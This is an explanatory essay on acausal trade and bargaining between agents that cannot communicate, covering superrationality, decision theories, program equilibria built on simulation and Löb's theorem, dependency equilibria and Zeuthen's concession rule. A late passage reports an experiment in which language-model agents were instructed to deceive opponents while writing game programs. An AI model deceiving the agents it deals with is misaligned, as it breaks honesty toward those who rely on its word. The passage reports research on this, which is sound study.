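# Bargaining and efficiency in acausal trade between agents that cannot communicate

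## How can agents trade if they can never communicate?

Acausal trade is a mutually beneficial exchange between agents who have no causal contact. They cannot send each other messages, check each other's work or punish cheating. Each does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. According to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, agents can sometimes reach such a deal without even being sure that the other exists. His simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, "either in the next room or the next universe".

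Acausal trade falls between decision theory, which asks what a single agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Ordinary trade relies on contracts, reputations and the prospect of future trade. Without these, the standard prediction is that agents won't trade, even when all of them would gain. A theory of acausal trade therefore has to explain why isolated agents would help each other at all, and how much help each should give when they can't negotiate.

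### The prisoner's dilemma without contact

In *Sanity and Survival*, a set of essays that includes his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, Hofstadter (1985) uses a prisoner's dilemma with small sums of money. Two strangers each send in one word, "cooperate" or "defect", and never learn who the other was. The first figure in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
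|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **Defect** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $5 instead of $3. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1 instead of nothing. So defecting is better whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this get $1 each when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

Hofstadter thinks this argument overlooks that both players face the same table, so if pure reasoning settles what to do in the dilemma, it settles it the same way for both. Similarly, two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. This rules out the outcomes where one player cooperates and the other defects. The players get $3 each if both cooperate or $1 each if both defect, and each prefers $3. Hofstadter calls this way of choosing superrationality: an agent assumes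 that others who reason as it does will choose as it does. He also checks whether a superrational pair might do better by randomising. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which keeps rising until p reaches 1, so they should always cooperate.

Hofstadter then tried it on twenty friends. Each friend gave a single answer, which was played against the answers of the other nineteen. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter thought some of the cooperators had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The result proves little about people in general, since the players were all friends of one author, but it does show that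 telling bright people they are all bright isn't enough to make their choices correlate.

There is some better evidence that people reason this way a little. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* cites experiments by Shafir and Tversky in which 97% of players defected when told that the other had defected, and 84% when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63% when told nothing. Someone who considers only what their choice causes should defect at least as often when told nothing as when told either choice. Oesterheld interprets the result as showing that a player's own choice is evidence about the other's choice only while the other's choice is unknown. He admits that the usual explanation is just that people are irrational.

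### What a choice can tell an agent

Whether superrationality is sound depends on what an agent may count in favour of an option. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the effects of its act. My act doesn't change my twin's, so under CDT I defect. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news. Learning that I have cooperated is good news if it means that my twin probably has too.

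Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third approach. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, given that the function returns the same output wherever it runs. Their test case is a dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. Mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and mutual defection $1,000 each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other nothing. Twins who follow CDT both defect and get $1,000 each. Twins who follow functional decision theory (FDT) recognize that they are reasoning identically and will make the same choice, so they both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to a sum although neither affects the other.

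EDT and FDT agree here but disagree in some other cases. Suppose that a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. On the simplest version of EDT, an agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it will get cancer. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not run a copy of its decision procedure. For acausal trade, this disagreement matters less than the view both theories share, that a link between two decisions can be a reason to act even when neither decision affects the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this idea in a formal model of learning agents, who treat their own deliberation as evidence about others who seem to deliberate similarly. It contrasts this with the usual causal approach.

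The agents' choices need not match perfectly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time and the opposite choice 10% of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating against such an opponent is worth 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 on average, and defecting is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.40. Cooperating is the better choice whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, anything much above 50% is enough, so how similar two agents have to be depends on the payoffs.

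Many decision theorists reject all of this and hold that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy. The debate is usually about Newcomb's problem, which David Lewis showed to have the same structure as the twin dilemma. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would leave the open one behind. According to Oesterheld, a survey of professional philosophers found that about 30% favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking only the closed one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) allows that Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma may differ. It classes the prisoner's dilemma between similar people with an "impersonal" variant of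 Newcomb's problem, and defends defection there. But the two players in its version know little about how the other decides, so its argument is good against cooperating with a vaguely similar stranger and weaker against cooperating with an agent whose reasoning one can predict well.

A follower of CDT can also have a reason to cooperate in some cases. Oesterheld imagines an agent who learns that someone will copy it overnight and make the copies play a dilemma the next day. The agent has an ordinary causal reason to commit to cooperating now, because the copies will inherit the commitment. This doesn't help with agents who already exist elsewhere, and acausal trade is mostly about those agents. The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that a predicted or correlated choice can count as a reason, and anyone who rejects that assumption should expect no acausal trade.

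### Trading by prediction and trading by resemblance

Superrational twins want different things only in the sense that each wants money for itself. Acausal trade extends the idea to agents with different aims and different things to offer, who may not resemble each other much. What links them is that each has a model of the other, in the clearest case because each knows the other's source code. Each follows a policy of the form "I help if you help". (If both have to predict the other before acting, they threaten to go round in circles, and there are simulation and proof methods for avoiding that.)

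Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) does not require agents to have detailed models of one another. The argument is that the universe is probably very large, so it probably contains many agents who think about such problems roughly as we do. If one agent decides to give some weight to the aims of the others, this is evidence that they decide likewise. An agent can even have reason to benefit someone who can't repay it, because its choice is linked to the choices of others who can. Oesterheld credits this point to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* treats superrationality under the name "subjunctive reciprocity".

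The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes these two mechanisms as typically different, because acausal trade relies on reciprocity while ECL relies on direct correlation. Oesterheld writes that superrationality may instead be a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents know enough to infer the correlation without explicitly modelling each other.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, goes further and sees no principled line between them. His reason is that agents in ECL have to work out the correlation between their choices. When two agents and their situations are similar but not identical, each agent has to work out what the other's reasoning would produce to learn what its own choice implies about the other. Both are doing this at once. Neither can settle its beliefs about the other before it starts choosing, because part of the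 choosing happens as those beliefs form. Two agents who simulate each other face almost the same problem.

I think Treutlein is right about the principle, but in practice information still affects the two kinds of trade differently. A trader who relies on prediction wants to know as much as possible about its partner. In ECL, such knowledge can remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld describes a postal worker who collects the answers to a game like Hofstadter's and tells each player, with near-perfect accuracy, how the others will choose. Once a player knows that, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the others' choices, so it may as well defect.

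Both mechanisms also have to work between agents whose values differ, since agents with identical aims have nothing to exchange. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents are much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, resemblance is strongest where there is least to gain from it. FDT may have a related problem. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports an argument by Sylvester Kollin that the theory might not support cooperation as broad as its proponents want. Prediction suffers less from this, because an agent can model another well even when their aims are quite different.

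### Separate rooms

Armstrong's 2017 sequence on acausal trade uses a simplified model that helps in working out the terms of a trade. Treutlein calls the sequence the most important related work for his own model. Armstrong's model has N rooms with at most one agent in each. Every agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. An agent acts only in its own room, where it can spend its effort on its own utility or give up some of that utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are, what the others want or whether a given room is occupied.

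Agents that can never reach each other's worlds can still have the ordinary reason to trade, which is that each is better placed than the other to produce something the other wants. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one agent wants only to reduce suffering and lives in a world where hardly any is left. Another values art and interesting things, and its world is already full of them but also full of suffering. The first agent could use its resources to produce 1 more unit of what it values or 100 units of what agents like the second value. The second has a similar opportunity in reverse.

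Armstrong leaves out three large matters. He keeps N finite because there is no settled way to rank outcomes in an infinite universe whose parts have no contact. He also sets aside how to compare utilities between agents. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, so "both gain equally" means nothing until someone fixes the units. Armstrong takes the numbers as given and calls a deal fair if both agents gain the same amount. Finally, he excludes deals made before existence, which are those an agent would have agreed to before knowing which utility function it would have. Under such deals, an agent might owe something even to agents who never come to exist, and in the extreme everyone would maximise one joint utility function. In Armstrong's model, an agent owes nothing to agents with different goals unless it gets something in return.

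### Two agents, one simple deal

Now suppose there are two rooms, and each agent is certain that the other exists and takes part. Call their utilities u₁ and u₂. An agent's marginal cost is how much of its own utility it gives up, per unit, to raise the other's utility slightly further. Once agent 1 has raised u₂ by x, its marginal cost is x, so the marginal cost starts at 0 and reaches 1 when u₂ has gone up by 1. Adding up the marginal costs from 0 to a shows that agent 1 gives up a²/2 in total to raise u₂ by a. The same is true for agent 2 raising u₁.

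The utilities here are additive, meaning that each is a sum of separate contributions from the two rooms. If agent 1 raises u₂ by a, and agent 2 raises u₁ by b, then

- agent 1 gains b − a²/2,
- agent 2 gains a − b²/2.

Suppose the two agents help each other equally, so that a = b. Each then gains a − a²/2. Both want to give more until the marginal cost reaches 1, because beyond that point an agent loses more by giving another unit than it gains from the unit it receives in return. Each therefore raises the other's utility by 1 and loses ½, for a net gain of ½. An agent's threshold is the marginal cost at which it stops helping, which is 1 here.

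If the agents reach no deal, neither helps the other and both gain 0. This outcome, (0, 0), is the disagreement point. Two agents who follow CDT also end up there. Helping lowers an agent's own utility and does not cause the other to help, so giving nothing is the best reply to anything the other does. When each agent can either give 1 unit of help or give none, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains ½ if both help and 0 if neither does, while if only one helps, the helper loses ½ and the other gains 1. By the same calculation as before, an agent relying only on the correlation between their choices does better by helping when the chance that the choices match is above 75%.

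The equal deal, in which each agent gives 1 and gains ½, is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other deal would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The two gains add up to (a − a²/2) + (b − b²/2), and each bracket reaches its maximum of ½ when that agent gives exactly 1. The total therefore can't exceed 1, and the equal deal already reaches 1, so any change that increased one agent's gain would reduce the other's.

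### Too many good deals

It isn't the only deal worth having, however.

| Agent 1 raises u₂ by | Agent 2 raises u₁ by | Agent 1 gains | Agent 2 gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Every row below the first leaves both agents better off than no deal. The deals with equal shares of 0.5 and 1.5 are wasteful, because both agents would prefer equal shares of 1. Like that deal, the last two rows are efficient, so only an appeal to fairness, not to waste, could persuade agent 1 to give up the fifth row. These rows are examples from a continuous range of possible deals.

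Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. It consists of a feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities the agents could jointly produce, and a disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that uses both to select one outcome from the feasible set. Agents that cannot communicate can't reach an outcome by making and refusing offers, so they have to arrive at the same one independently. An agent that gives only if its partner does its part in the same deal will give nothing to a partner it expects to act on a different deal.

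Superrationality is enough to solve the mirrored example. *Superrational types* (2018) states the rule for symmetric games, which is that players consider only the cases in which they all use the same strategy and choose the one with the highest payoff. Here that means a = b = 1. But the rule requires symmetry, and agents in different parts of the universe will hardly ever be mirror images of each other.

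Treutlein gives a lopsided case, which he derives from Armstrong's. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either one's utility. A unit spent on Alice is always worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob has diminishing returns: if either agent spends s units on him, he gets √(2s), and the amounts he gets from each agent's spending are added together. If both spend only on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. That is inefficient, because Bob's last units add little to his utility, while Alice's first few would add much more. If Alice spends 2 units on Bob and Bob spends 3 on Alice, she gets 11 and he gets 4.

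They could also both spend a little less on Bob, or a little more. The efficient deals that beat no deal range from one where Bob stays at 3.16 and Alice rises to 12.5, to one where Alice stays at 10 and Bob rises to about 4.47. The rule "do the same as the other" doesn't single out a deal in this range, since Alice and Bob have different resources and different utilities. The deal that "gain equally" selects depends on how their utilities are scaled. Alice has to predict which deal Bob will act on, and Bob's choice depends on which one he predicts Alice will choose.

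## How does an agent model another that is modelling it?

Suppose Alice tries to predict Bob's choice by running a copy of his reasoning. Bob's reasoning includes running a copy of hers. That copy runs a copy of Bob's, which runs another copy of hers, and so on. No copy can finish before the copy inside it does, so Alice never gets an answer, however fast her computer is.

If two agents both follow the rule "I help if and only if you help", the rule allows either both or neither to help. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that expanding such a rule any finite number of times doesn't determine which outcome occurs. So whatever stops the regress also decides whether the agents help each other.

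Most work on this problem belongs to open-source game theory, which studies computer programs that read each other's code before they act. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares the main proposals in a dilemma like Hofstadter's, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Each player still gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

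### Comparing code

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program receives the other's code as input. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one while the other's stayed the same. (This is a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome, applied to the choice of programs.)

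The simplest cooperative program compares its own text with its opponent's. If they are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It never runs its opponent, so it avoids an infinite regress. Two players who both submit it get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

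Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, the game theory term for a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others could force on it if it responded as well as it could.

But the equilibrium is very brittle. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a case in which someone from a different community writes a slightly different version of the matching program. Because the two texts differ, both programs defect, even if the only difference is one renamed variable. Agents who can't communicate can't agree on a text in advance, so code matching lets them cooperate in hardly any cases beyond that of Hofstadter's twins.

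### Simulating with a way out

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that avoids infinite regress by randomizing. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

If two such programs, A and B, play each other with ε = 0.1, A has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs B, which has a 10% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs A again. Each run has the same chance of being the last, so a chain contains ten runs on average, and fewer than one chain in a hundred goes past 44. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so A and B always cooperate.

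If B is instead a program that always defects, A cooperates blindly 10% of the time and otherwise simulates B and copies its defection. The defector then gets 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 on average, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. In general a defector gets 1 + 3ε, which exceeds 3 only if ε is above 2/3, so two programs like A are in equilibrium for any smaller ε above zero. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Here the copied move comes from a simulation, so the players have some of the incentive to cooperate that they would have in a repeated game, even though they play only once. The program responds to what its opponent does, so renaming a variable in the opponent's code makes no difference.

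With three agents, the method breaks down if each program simulates both of the others. Each run can start two more, so the tree of simulations may grow faster than random stopping can end its branches. Cooper and colleagues calculate that at ε = 0.1, the tree has at most about an 11% chance of ever finishing. Their own program limits the tree's depth by first drawing a random number of rounds, then controlling the random numbers it gives its simulations so that each starts at an earlier round.

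If all the programs can read one shared sequence of random numbers, this design can achieve almost all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Agents in separate universes presumably have no shared sequence, and without one the result fails in general. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, but a pirate who defects can get 14. The others can reduce everyone's payoff to 9 by hiring lawyers, but only if two pirates do so at the same time. Programs that randomise separately can't coordinate this well enough, so a pirate can average at least 10.66 by defecting three-quarters of the time. No other simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation in this game either.

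The exception to this negative result matters more for acausal trade. When utilities are additive, as they are in Armstrong's rooms, programs can sustain the wide range of outcomes even without shared randomness. In one such game, two players can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, while a third player can move 3 from one of them to the other. A player who defects gains 5, but loses 3 if the other player retaliates and another 3 if the third player imposes the penalty. Each response has a probability of at least 1 − ε, so defecting leaves the player worse off on average when 5 is less than 6(1 − ε), or when ε is below 1/6.

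Sometimes only one side has to simulate the other. In a trust game from the same paper, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4, and player 1 runs that program before deciding. There is no regress because player 2's program doesn't simulate player 1. But player 1 has to run it twice and send the money only if both runs return $4. With a single check, player 2 could submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. The program would pass the check 75% of the time, and player 2 would then make $3 on average, for an expected $2.25 instead of the $2 from always returning $4. In the prisoner's dilemma, one-way modelling doesn't help, since the best reply to a program that always cooperates is to defect.

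### Proving instead of simulating

An agent can also reason about its partner without running it. One program, usually called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a copy of itself it seems stuck, because it can cooperate only by finding a proof that it cooperates.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, solves this problem. By this theorem, a system that can prove □x → x ("if x is provable, then x is true") can also prove x. Here, x is the statement that both programs cooperate.

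1. Suppose that x is provable. Then each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate, and x is true.
2. Step 1 uses only the programs' code, so the system can carry it out. It can therefore prove □x → x.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove x.
4. The searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The search has no limit here, but a real program has to stop at some point. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two programs that limit their search this way still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

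Payor's lemma is a more recent result with a similar use. It applies to agents who cooperate if they can prove □x → x, so their code guarantees that □(□x → x) → x. The lemma says that x then follows. Its proof uses two standard rules. If the system proves p, it also proves □p, and if it proves p → q, it also proves □p → □q.

1. x → (□x → x), which holds whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
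3. □(□x → x) → x, from the agents' code.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is now proved.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem has to construct a sentence that refers to itself, and this one doesn't.

Critch argues that agents in acausal trade should prefer such arguments to simulations, because nested arguments take much less computation and don't overflow as nested simulations do. The six-line proof supports this for the regress, since it handles every level of "A predicts that B predicts" at once, but the agents still have to find the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines programs that search all proofs up to a given length, and calls that search computationally impractical. It establishes what the programs do through computer-checked theorems, without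 running the searches. By contrast, two of Oesterheld's simulating programs with ε = 0.1 need about ten runs each.

The kind of partner also matters. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, while simulating one only requires running it. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament of arbitrary programs in which analysis of opponents' code went so badly that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Critch's comparison seems right for agents whose reasoning is simple enough to write down, but simulation looks easier for opaque agents.

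### When the methods differ

Agents who can't communicate can't agree on a method, so it matters whether different methods work together. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that several do. For example, DUPOC cooperates with the simulating program if it can prove that the simulator will cooperate. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the simulator, either blindly or by copying DUPOC. So if the simulator's cooperation is provable, the simulator cooperates. By Löb's theorem, it follows that its cooperation is provable, and both programs cooperate. The code-matching program doesn't achieve mutual cooperation with any of the others.

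Another program in the comparison, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ before it cooperates. This is meant to avoid wasting cooperation on agents that would cooperate with anyone. The simulating program with ε = 0.1 defects against an unconditional defector 90% of the time, so it meets the requirement if θ is 0.9. If θ is 0.95, it does not, and PrudentBot defects.

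CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", sounds friendlier than DUPOC, but it defects against a copy of itself, since Löb's theorem applies just as well to the statement "this program defects". How CUPOD and DUPOC act against each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC therefore exploits CUPOD, even though each program's choice depends on the other's.

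### Experiments with programs that read each other

Duclaux and colleagues also computed the equilibria among eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, in a dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points of the whole set, in three separate groups. In the first group, both players always cooperate. In the second, both cooperate with probability 11/18 and each gets 1.5 on average. In the third, both always defect. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible here, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

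In simulations where programs with above-average payoffs spread, every population of these eight programs reached full cooperation. Selection over time can therefore lead to cooperation when equilibrium alone does not, but an isolated agent making a single choice has no such history to rely on. Cooperation is also easier to reach in this dilemma because it has one obviously best symmetric outcome.

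In a further experiment, each program received a signal that gave it only a probability distribution over which program it was facing. It cooperated if it put enough probability on opponents it would have cooperated with. With a threshold of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty needed to know the opponent's identity exactly. The percentages depend on the eight programs and the type of signal, so they are weak evidence of how much a real trader has to know.

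Language models make it possible to test less formal kinds of reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. This task is easier than Alice's, because the opponent in the test is fixed and isn't modelling anyone.

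Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. In each of ten runs, the agents wrote new programs ten times and could read the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first round, as the agents came to rely on the record of earlier play. The results may therefore not carry over to acausal trade, where there is no earlier play to learn from.

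Glass's game is closer to a single exchange. A "dictator" reads the recipient's strategy, a short document in plain English, and then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 applied each of nine strategies as dictator against all nine as recipients, making 81 decisions. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, won with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. An OpenAI model agreed with 79 of the decisions, and another Anthropic model agreed with 78.

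When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent outcomes, and all three models chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge, not the strategy. In the tournament, one judge interprets both documents, whereas two isolated agents would each have to resolve the circularity alone and would need some reason to think the other would resolve it the same way.

### Resemblance without a model

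All the programs described so far depend on seeing some of the partner's reasoning. Suppose each player could always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only stable outcomes would then be those of the original game without code reading, provided the players don't randomise over programs. That means mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and nobody helping in Armstrong's rooms.

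This result assumes that a player who considers switching programs holds the other player's program fixed. A superrational agent doesn't do that, because it treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. So the result doesn't necessarily rule out cooperation in ECL, even though agents there may know hardly anything about each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that some program equilibria already depend on similarity between the players. Examples include the equilibria of the code-matching program and of a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. DUPOC and Oesterheld's simulating program don't depend on similarity.

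The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's notion of a dependency equilibrium describes what resemblance can support. Treutlein adapts it to ECL. It is a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of the agents' actions. Such a belief implies, for each action an agent could take, how the others will probably act if it takes that one. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for every agent i,

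E[uᵢ | a] ≥ E[uᵢ | a′]

for every action a that has positive probability and every alternative a′. Each side is the agent's expected utility given that it takes the action in question. An action with zero probability would leave its side undefined, so the definition starts from beliefs that give every combination a small chance and lets the unwanted chances shrink to zero.

Here is such a belief for the prisoner's dilemma:

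| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
| **Defect** | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

If the agent cooperates, the other almost certainly does too, and the agent expects 0.9898/0.9899 × 3, or very nearly 3. If it defects, the other probably defects as well, and the agent expects (0.0100 × 1 + 0.0001 × 4)/0.0101, or about 1.03. As the chance of mutual defection shrinks to zero, and the chances of a mismatch shrink faster still, the two expectations approach 3 and 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one, because an agent that believes the other will defect either way expects 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating.

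Cooperation depends on the agents believing that their actions are correlated. Treutlein shows that if they believe their actions are independent, a dependency equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium. With additive utilities, each agent then pursues only its own values.

The definition requires only that the agents' actions be optimal given the belief. It doesn't explain why the other agent would defect in response to a defection it can't observe. For programs, the code explains this, but in ECL the explanation has to be that the agents resemble each other, and real agents may not be similar enough.

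### Modelling doesn't choose the deal

Spohn proved that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein generalises this folk theorem to agents who are uncertain about each other's values and situations and who can choose from a continuous range of actions.

In a simple game with two agents, a belief can make it optimal for both to carry out a deal that gives each at least its Nash equilibrium payoff. The belief gives almost all the probability to both agents carrying out the deal. It spreads the rest so that, if either agent does anything else, the other almost certainly plays its part in the Nash equilibrium. An agent that departs from the deal then expects at most its Nash payoff, so it can't expect to gain by departing.

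In the two-room example, the Nash equilibrium is that neither agent helps and both gain 0. In a deal where agent 1 gives 0.9 and agent 2 gives 1.11, agent 1 believes that it will gain 0.71 if it does its part and get nothing from agent 2 otherwise. Agent 2 believes the same about its own gain of 0.28, so neither wants to depart from the deal. But beliefs of this kind also support the deal with the roles reversed and the equal deal where each gives 1. For Alice and Bob, such beliefs support every efficient deal that leaves neither of them worse off.

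Programs that read each other also leave open which deal to choose. Agents that check for matching code can write any of these deals into their programs. Simulation does settle on an amount, but only from amounts already written into the programs. Suppose that agent 1's program gives 1 outright with probability 0.1, and otherwise simulates agent 2's program and gives the same amount. Agent 2's program is identical except that its outright gift is 0.5. Every chain of simulations then ends at one of these two gifts. Agent 1 gives 1 about 53% of the time and 0.5 otherwise, and for agent 2 the percentages are reversed. Both programs halt and both agents help, but the method doesn't justify the choice of outright gifts.

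Treutlein notes that the folk theorem covers the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two agents' gains. The theorem equally covers the wasteful deal in which each agent gives 1.5.

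## How could imagined concessions select one deal?

Correlated beliefs and programs that read each other's code can support a wide range of deals, so isolated agents still need a rule that selects one. When negotiators can talk, they narrow the range by making concessions. Each first proposes a deal that favors itself, then accepts less until they agree. Agents who know each other's utilities could instead work out how such a negotiation would go and act on the result. But both would have to use the same fixed rule for concessions, or they might imagine different negotiations.

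The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a suitable rule in 1930, and the game theorist John Harsanyi returned to it in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956). According to *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964), Harsanyi translated Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the highest product of gains.

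### Who concedes next?

*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the kind of negotiation to which the rule applies. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, each agent either concedes or repeats its last offer. They reach agreement once one agent is offered at least as much as its own proposal would give it. If both repeat their offers in the same round, the negotiation breaks down and they get their disagreement utilities. If the list of possible deals is finite, the process must end, because the agents eventually run out of concessions to make.

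Zeuthen's rule determines who should concede. For each agent, it compares the loss from accepting the other's offer with the loss from a breakdown:

Z = (utility of own offer − utility of other's offer) / (utility of own offer − disagreement utility)

The agent with the lower Z concedes, and both concede if their Z values are equal. A concession should be just large enough that the other agent has to concede next.

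Z is the highest risk of breakdown that an agent should take by holding out for its own offer. Suppose that agent 1's own offer is worth 9 to it, agent 2's offer is worth 2, and no deal is worth 0. If agent 1 accepts agent 2's offer, it gets 2 for certain. If it holds out and agent 2 refuses with probability p, it expects 9(1 − p). Holding out is better if p is below 7/9, so agent 1's Z is 7/9, or about 78%.

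In an example negotiation, the efficient deals lie on the curve u₂ = 10 − u₁²/10, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Agent 1 opens with (9, 1.9), and agent 2 opens with (2, 9.6). Each concession changes u₁ by one unit.

| Round | Agent 1's offer | Agent 2's offer | Z₁ | Z₂ | Products of the two offers | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 1.9) | (2, 9.6) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 17.1 and 19.2 | Agent 1 |
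| 2 | (8, 3.6) | (2, 9.6) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 28.8 and 19.2 | Agent 2 |
| 3 | (8, 3.6) | (3, 9.1) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 28.8 and 27.3 | Agent 2 |
| 4 | (8, 3.6) | (4, 8.4) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 28.8 and 33.6 | Agent 1 |
| 5 | (7, 5.1) | (4, 8.4) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 35.7 and 33.6 | Agent 2 |
| 6 | (7, 5.1) | (5, 7.5) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 35.7 and 37.5 | Agent 1 |
| 7 | (6, 6.4) | (5, 7.5) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 38.4 and 37.5 | Agent 2 |

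After round 7, agent 2 also offers (6, 6.4), and they agree. Smaller steps would bring them closer to the exact Nash solution, which is about (5.77, 6.67) and has a product of 38.5.

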